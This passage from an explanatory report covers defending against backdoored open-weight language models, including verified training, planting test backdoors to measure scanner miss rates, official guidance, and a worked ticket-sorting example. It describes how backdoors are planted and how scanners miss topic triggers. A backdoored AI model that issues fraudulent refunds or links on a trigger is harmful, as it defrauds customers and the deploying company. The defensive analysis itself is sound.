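In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a stable tool for signing models. It is unclear how many publishers use this or a similar tool in 2026, so a recipient has to check whether each model is signed.

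Training records can provide more. A useful record identifies the base model, data, code, settings and random numbers, and includes a fingerprint for each file. By itself, the record is only the publisher's account and may be false or incomplete, but others can check it. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine provenance checks with other measures, since no single safeguard is sufficient.

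The most direct check is to repeat the training. If the uploader fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens and shares the data and code, the company can repeat the fine-tuning in about an hour on one suitable GPU setup, for a few dollars. It would then have its own copy and wouldn't need the uploader's file. But repeating pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model of this size, would take about 1.7 million GPU-hours by the earlier cost formula, or about $5 million at $3 an hour.

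Two training runs may not produce identical weights, even without tampering, because different hardware can round numbers differently. A small mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, but accepting small mismatches could let some tampering go undetected. If the recorded data contains poisoned examples, repeating the training exactly will reproduce the backdoor, so someone still has to examine the data.

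When repeating the training costs too much, an independent auditor could observe the original training, or the trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that the computation followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs currently require considerably more work than the training itself, according to Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. They are also better suited to a customer who only rents computing power than to one who relies on the trainer to choose the method and data.

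Either check has to include the random numbers used in training. In the 2022 result for visible weights, a dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, while using exactly the agreed data and algorithm. The customer can prevent this by supplying the numbers, by requiring proof that the trainer drew them correctly, or by having several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

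Verified training would also make Kaneko's theorem more useful. If the random numbers were generated honestly and nobody edited the weights afterwards, a backdoor could have entered only through the base model or the training data. If it came from labels in that data, its trigger rule can't be cryptographically hidden from a defender with enough examples. The proof would still not cover poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key, or a backdoor already in the base model unless someone had verified that model's training too.

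## How should a recipient choose and test defences?

No proof covers the company's model, so the company has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to use it. A sensible first step is to consider the harm a backdoor could do, because that determines how much checking the model needs.

### The procedure

1. State what a backdoor could do in this use. The trigger doesn't matter yet. For each kind of output and each tool the model can call, ask what would happen if an attacker chose the output. Ask also who would supply the trigger. A dishonest customer could type a secret phrase, but a backdoor that responds to a topic could act on honest customers' tickets, for instance by adding a fraudulent link to the reply.
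2. List the access, data and staff available. The list should cover the weights, a reference model from a source worth trusting, clean examples, GPU memory, and somebody with time to investigate alarms.
3. Rule out every method that needs more than this.
4. Among the rest, prefer methods that researchers have tested on the same kind and size of model, against backdoors that could do the harm in question. A ROC-AUC of 0.90 on 8-billion-parameter language models should interest the company more than 0.99 on image classifiers.
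5. Test the best one or two locally, on models with known backdoors.
6. Set the alarm threshold and the response before scanning the received model. A team that has already seen the score, and wants to launch next week, will easily find a reason to raise the threshold. The response should name who investigates and for how long, and say what happens if the investigation settles nothing.
7. Scan the model. Then accept it, repair it, restrict it (use it with fewer powers or for fewer tasks) or reject it.
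8. Repeat the scan after every update, fine-tune or compression, and test the version that will actually run.

The first four steps may take only an afternoon and can be enough to reach a decision. A recipient whose model only suggests memo titles can probably stop after the first step.

Official advice supports the last step. In a draft outline of security controls, NIST (2026) proposes that organisations scan an AI system when they deploy it, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries jointly recommend keeping a register of the exact model versions an organisation has tested and approved. Without a register, an engineer may load a newer file under the same name and assume that the earlier scan still applies.

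### Testing on models with known backdoors

The company can find out how often a detector misses backdoors by planting harmless ones in other copies of the same model and scanning those copies. Microsoft tested its scanner this way. Scanning only the download can't show the miss rate, because the company doesn't know whether the download contains a backdoor.

The copies should start from the original developer's model, which the company fine-tunes on its own tickets. If the company made them from the download, and the download had a backdoor, every "clean" copy would have it too, and the company would count correct alarms as false ones.

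Suppose the company makes 20 clean copies and 20 with one test backdoor each. The planted response should be harmless and easy to count, such as a call to a dummy refund tool that isn't connected to any account. Ten of the triggers are phrases and ten are topics, since the company worries about both. The intensity of training also varies. An engineer checks that every test backdoor works and that all 40 copies sort ordinary tickets about equally well. The engineer keeps the copies on an isolated machine so that nobody deploys one by mistake. A colleague who doesn't know which copies have backdoors then runs the detector.

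The company can also use the clean copies to set a threshold. If it flags only models that score higher than all 20 copies, it will wrongly flag a new clean model of the same kind about 5% of the time (1 in 21), because each of the 21 models is equally likely to have the highest score. This rate is an average over possible sets of copies, and for an unlucky set the true rate could be as high as 14%. Lowering the average to 1% would take 99 clean copies.

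Suppose that nine of the ten phrase backdoors score above the threshold but only two of the ten topic backdoors do. The overall detection rate of 55% describes neither group well. A clean scan is fairly good evidence against a phrase trigger but almost no evidence against a topic trigger. Even for phrase triggers, the true detection rate could be as low as 61%, because the company tested only ten such models.

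At the earlier prices, training and scanning 40 copies would cost about $250 in compute. A week of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, adds $4,000. A recipient that can't spend this much could still make three copies of each kind. If a tool caught all three, that would only support a detection rate of at least 37%, but if it missed all three, the recipient would have good reason to try another tool.

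The company can use the same copies to test repairs. It knows their triggers, so it can try several settings and measure attack success and accuracy for each. It should run each repair more than once, and apply it to the clean copies to see how much a needless repair would reduce accuracy. Because the company fine-tunes every month, it should also fine-tune a few repaired copies on new tickets and check whether the test backdoor comes back. To test a run-time filter, it can send tickets with and without the trigger, then record how many of each the filter stops and how long each ticket waits.

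It is also worth planting a test phrase in a copy of the downloaded model and running the detector on it. If the detector doesn't find the phrase, something about this model may be interfering with the scan, and a clean result on the original download would be little evidence that it has no backdoor.

Bad results in a local test are more informative than good ones. If a detector misses simple trigger phrases in the company's own kind of model, it is not worth using on the download. A good result shows only that the detector catches backdoors the company thought of and planted by ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker may have used another method or tried the same detector beforehand. The clean copies may also match the download poorly, because the uploader used different data and settings. Since every copy comes from the original model, the test can't reveal a backdoor that was already in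 it.

### Reading a defence paper

A recipient can't test every published method, so it has to choose based on what researchers report. Abad and colleagues end their review with recommendations for defence developers, most of which a reader can also turn into questions about a published method.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Can the recipient run it? | Public code, which about 80% of the 183 papers provided |
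| Were the test models varied? | More than one family of designs, and both easy and hard data; many tests on similar models add little |
| Were the attacks varied? | Recent attacks as well as old ones, and simple ones as well as difficult ones |
| Could the attacks hide in different places? | Backdoors that are hard to see in the input, in the activations and in the weights; only 9 of the 183 papers measured this |
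| What happens to a clean model? | Accuracy with the defence in place and no backdoor present |
| Was the comparison fair? | The same effort spent on tuning every method, or default settings for all |
| How much do results vary? | Several runs, with an average and a measure of spread |
| How long does it take? | Running time on stated hardware, next to the time without the defence |
| Did anyone try to beat it? | An attack built against this defence, with results, and not just a paragraph about the possibility |

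Simple attacks belong on the list because a defence that handles harder attacks may still fail against simple ones. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, the classic patch attack still worked on 93.8% of triggered CIFAR-100 pictures even with one defence in place.

Few papers would meet every item on the checklist, so it is better for deciding what to test first than for rejecting methods outright. A paper on language models that omits running time is more promising for the company than a thorough paper on images, because the company can measure running time itself in an hour.

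### Scanning, or trusted sources and limits?

The company could put most of its effort into examining the model, or into getting models from sources it trusts and limiting what any model can do. It can do both, but it has to divide its engineers' time between them.

The case for scanning is that no other defence examines what the model has learned. A reputable publisher can unknowingly release a model with a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, and Reese and colleagues warn that insiders with legitimate access to data and weights can plant one deliberately. Limiting what a model can do doesn't help when the damage is in the output users asked for. A coding assistant has to write code, for example, so a backdoor that adds a subtle security flaw to that code needs no extra permissions. One scan by a hub can also serve everyone who downloads the file, and even an imperfect scan makes attackers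 do more work.

People who favour trusted sources and limits can reply that these work whether the trigger is a phrase, a topic or something nobody has thought of. Suppose the software around the company's model automatically pays refunds under $20, up to $300 a day, and sends the rest to an employee. If a weekly review catches any abuse, a backdoor can cost at most $2,100 in refunds. The same limits protect against natural trojans, jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes. However, they take up employees' time, about 67 hours a year if an employee spends two minutes on each of 2,000 refunds.

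Part of the disagreement is about how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say attackers are already poisoning training data, and mention 2025 research in which several organisations had been victims. But poisoned data can simply make a model worse, so this doesn't show how often poisoning leaves a working backdoor in a model that others download.

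Whether a scan is worth its cost depends on how common backdoors are and how much damage one could do. In the earlier example of a bank that screens 200 models a year, scanning and following up alarms cost about $96 a model. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scan catches 90% of backdoors, it pays for itself when a backdoor would do more than roughly $107,000 of damage. If only one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, the damage would have to exceed about $1 million. If limits have already reduced the possible damage to $2,100, the scan pays for itself only if more than about one model in 20 has a backdoor.

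People also disagree about how good scanners will become, and Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about scanners for large language models. They call the established detection methods obsolete for these models and write that models are growing faster than defences improve. They list models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas their programme left largely unexplored. "Obsolete" seems too strong for models about the size of the company's, since BAIT and Microsoft's scanner have both done well on them. The word fits topic triggers and very large models better. A recipient who plans to use a model next month should not count on future scanners, but hub operators have good reason to fund research on them.

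The disagreement about how well limits on a model's actions prevent harm is the easiest to settle, because each recipient can examine its own use of the model. Limits work well when the dangerous actions are few and software can check them, as with refunds. They work badly when the model mainly produces things that people can't easily verify, such as code or a summary of a long medical record. For those uses, recipients have to rely much more on the source of the model and the quality of the scan.

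A recipient should therefore usually set limits first, since this does not require knowing whether the model has a backdoor, and then scan for the harms that remain. If a trusted source offers an equally good model, the recipient should choose that model before taking either step.

### What do official bodies advise?

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have models tested before they go into critical systems, either by a dedicated "AI red team", which attacks the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, or by a certification body. They advise combining several layers of defence, including careful sourcing of data, checks on where models come from, run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour. Microsoft also recommends evaluating models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Independent testing matters partly because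 the person who wants to deploy a model is badly placed to judge it. Most companies have no red team, but a colleague from another department could keep the list of test backdoors and approve the threshold.

Governments offer little to a recipient who wants a standard backdoor test. Joint guidance from eight countries, which the agencies updated in March 2026, comes closest to addressing the company's problem. It explicitly describes backdoors in models, and recommends using trusted sources, keeping a documented list of each model's components and training data, testing every new version, and monitoring inputs and outputs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes in the update, which added advice on testing that models behave as expected. The guidance doesn't specify which triggers to try, how many models to test or what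 detection rate is good enough.

The guidance presents tests of ordinary performance as a way to notice poisoning, but a good backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged. It also recommends pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, mainly to break up hidden malware but also to reduce some poisoning attacks. However, neither pruning nor fine-tuning has reliably removed backdoors from language models. The guidance is sounder in warning that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify and that users should assess them for themselves, which is a good reason to run a local test.

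In the United States, NIST's draft outline would have organisations set their own quality measures, which can include resistance to known types of attack, and deploy only models that meet them. It would also give every model the least access it needs for its job. The outline names no backdoor test, and it covers predictive systems, such as one that screens job applications, and not models that write text. NIST plans a separate volume for those. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline after its update of October 20, 2026. (The title changed that month because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

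The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for federal agencies in July 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies should treat a model as proprietary software of incomplete provenance, and manage its risk more strictly, if they can't see how it was trained. By that rule, nearly every open-weight model needs stricter management, including the company's. The advice usefully corrects the idea that a model is open to inspection because anybody can download it, but it leaves each agency to choose the stricter measures.

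American agencies may get more practical help when they buy AI systems. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI during purchasing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also assessed individual open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would be sensible for a purchasing office that evaluates models for many agencies to run backdoor tests, since it could spread the cost among them.

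European guidance is moving towards common minimum requirements. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers the whole life of an AI system. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site, reported in January 2026 that the standard addresses data poisoning and manipulated models, and that the UK government would update its own code of practice to match. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, mentions protecting third-party components and checking robustness through "structured testing", which could include a backdoor test but doesn't have to. The standard appears to be voluntary, since its entry in the Estonian catalogue (EVS, 2025) lists no related directive or regulation.

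Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. It doesn't prescribe a particular test. Software that sorts support tickets probably isn't high-risk.

### The company's decision

The company first checks whether it needs the download. It fine-tunes the original 8-billion-parameter model on last year's tickets, which costs a few dollars, and compares the result with the download. Suppose its own version sorts 88% of tickets correctly and the community's version 94%. On 100,000 tickets a year, at $2 for each mistake, the download saves $12,000 a year. If the gap were only one percentage point, the download would save $2,000 a year, which is less than the cost of a local test. The company could then reasonably skip the test and use its own version.

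The company then lists the possible harms. It estimates that a backdoor with unrestricted use of the refund tool could cost $200,000 before the finance department noticed. The order-lookup tool could reveal other customers' addresses. Replies could contain fraudulent links, and tickets about fraud could go to the wrong team.

The company has the weights, a signed copy of the original model, thousands of tickets, a rented GPU and one engineer. It can't use a weight-analysis classifier, which would need hundreds of labelled models. Its remaining options are a comparison with the original weights, Microsoft's scanner and BAIT. The company tries Microsoft's scanner first because Microsoft's tests included 8-billion-parameter models. As described above, the scanner catches nine of ten phrases and two of ten topics.

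Before scanning the download, the company writes down three rules. If an alarm leads to a phrase that reliably produces undeserved refunds in the download but has no effect in the company's own version, the company will reject the download and tell the hub. It could make the model unlearn the phrase, but an uploader who planted one backdoor may have planted others. If the company investigates an alarm for eight hours without reaching a conclusion, the model may sort tickets but not call tools. If there is no alarm, the model may call tools within limits.

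Suppose the scan raises no alarm. The company assumes a pessimistic base rate of 1 backdoored model in 100, with half of all backdoors triggered by phrases and half by topics. A clean scan then lowers the risk only to about 1 in 210, because the scan would miss most backdoors triggered by topics. The table shows what the scan and the refund limits contribute.

| Protection | Chance of a backdoor | Largest loss from refunds | Expected loss |
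|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Clean scan | 1 in 210 | $200,000 | $950 |
| Refund limits | 1 in 100 | $2,100 | $21 |
| Both | 1 in 210 | $2,100 | $10 |

The scan roughly halves the expected loss, while the limits remove about 99% of it. These figures are based on the company's guesses, but the limits would reduce the loss more than the scan at any base rate, since the share they remove doesn't depend on it.

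The company therefore restricts the model to sorting tickets, drafting replies and proposing refunds. Separate software, which the model can't change, enforces the refund limits, lets the model look up only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, and removes links that aren't on an approved list. An employee reviews the refunds each week and looks for odd phrases that several of the tickets share. The company reruns the scanner after each monthly fine-tune and on the compressed version, but repeats the whole local test only when it changes the base model or the scanner.

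The choice would be different if the same model ran on a provider's server and the company could only query it. The company could no longer repair the model, and of its three detection methods it could use only BAIT, and only if the provider returned token probabilities. A local test would be possible only if the provider let customers fine-tune the model. The provider could also replace the model without notice, so earlier scan results might no longer apply.

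In that case the company should put more effort into the contract and into checking individual actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest writing security requirements and audit rights into contracts. The company would also want a fixed model version, notice of changes, and a statement of whose weights the provider is running. It could use a text version of STRIP on the 5,000 tickets a year that propose a refund. With 100 altered copies of each ticket, this takes 500,000 extra runs a year instead of the ten million needed to filter every ticket.

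The joint guidance describes comparing the answers of several models, since a compromised one may answer differently from the others. Running those 5,000 tickets through a second model from an unrelated supplier would be cheaper still, because it would need only 5,000 extra runs. The company could send every disagreement to an employee. The phrase "lavender invoice" would be unlikely to work on both models. If the provider wouldn't keep the model version fixed, the company should withhold the refund tool or choose a model it can download.

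Suppose instead that the company has the weights but the model only sorts tickets and can't call tools or write to customers. The worst a backdoor can do is send an attacker's ticket to the wrong team, which the company thinks might cost it $5,000 a year. At the pessimistic base rate of 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 a year, so a local test costing more than $4,000 isn't worth running. The company should still check the file format and the chat template, which takes minutes. Running the scanner once would reduce expected losses by about $25 a year and take half an hour of an engineer's time, so the company could reasonably skip it. It can accept the model and have someone read a few of the tickets marked "no action needed" each week, which would also catch the model's ordinary mistakes.
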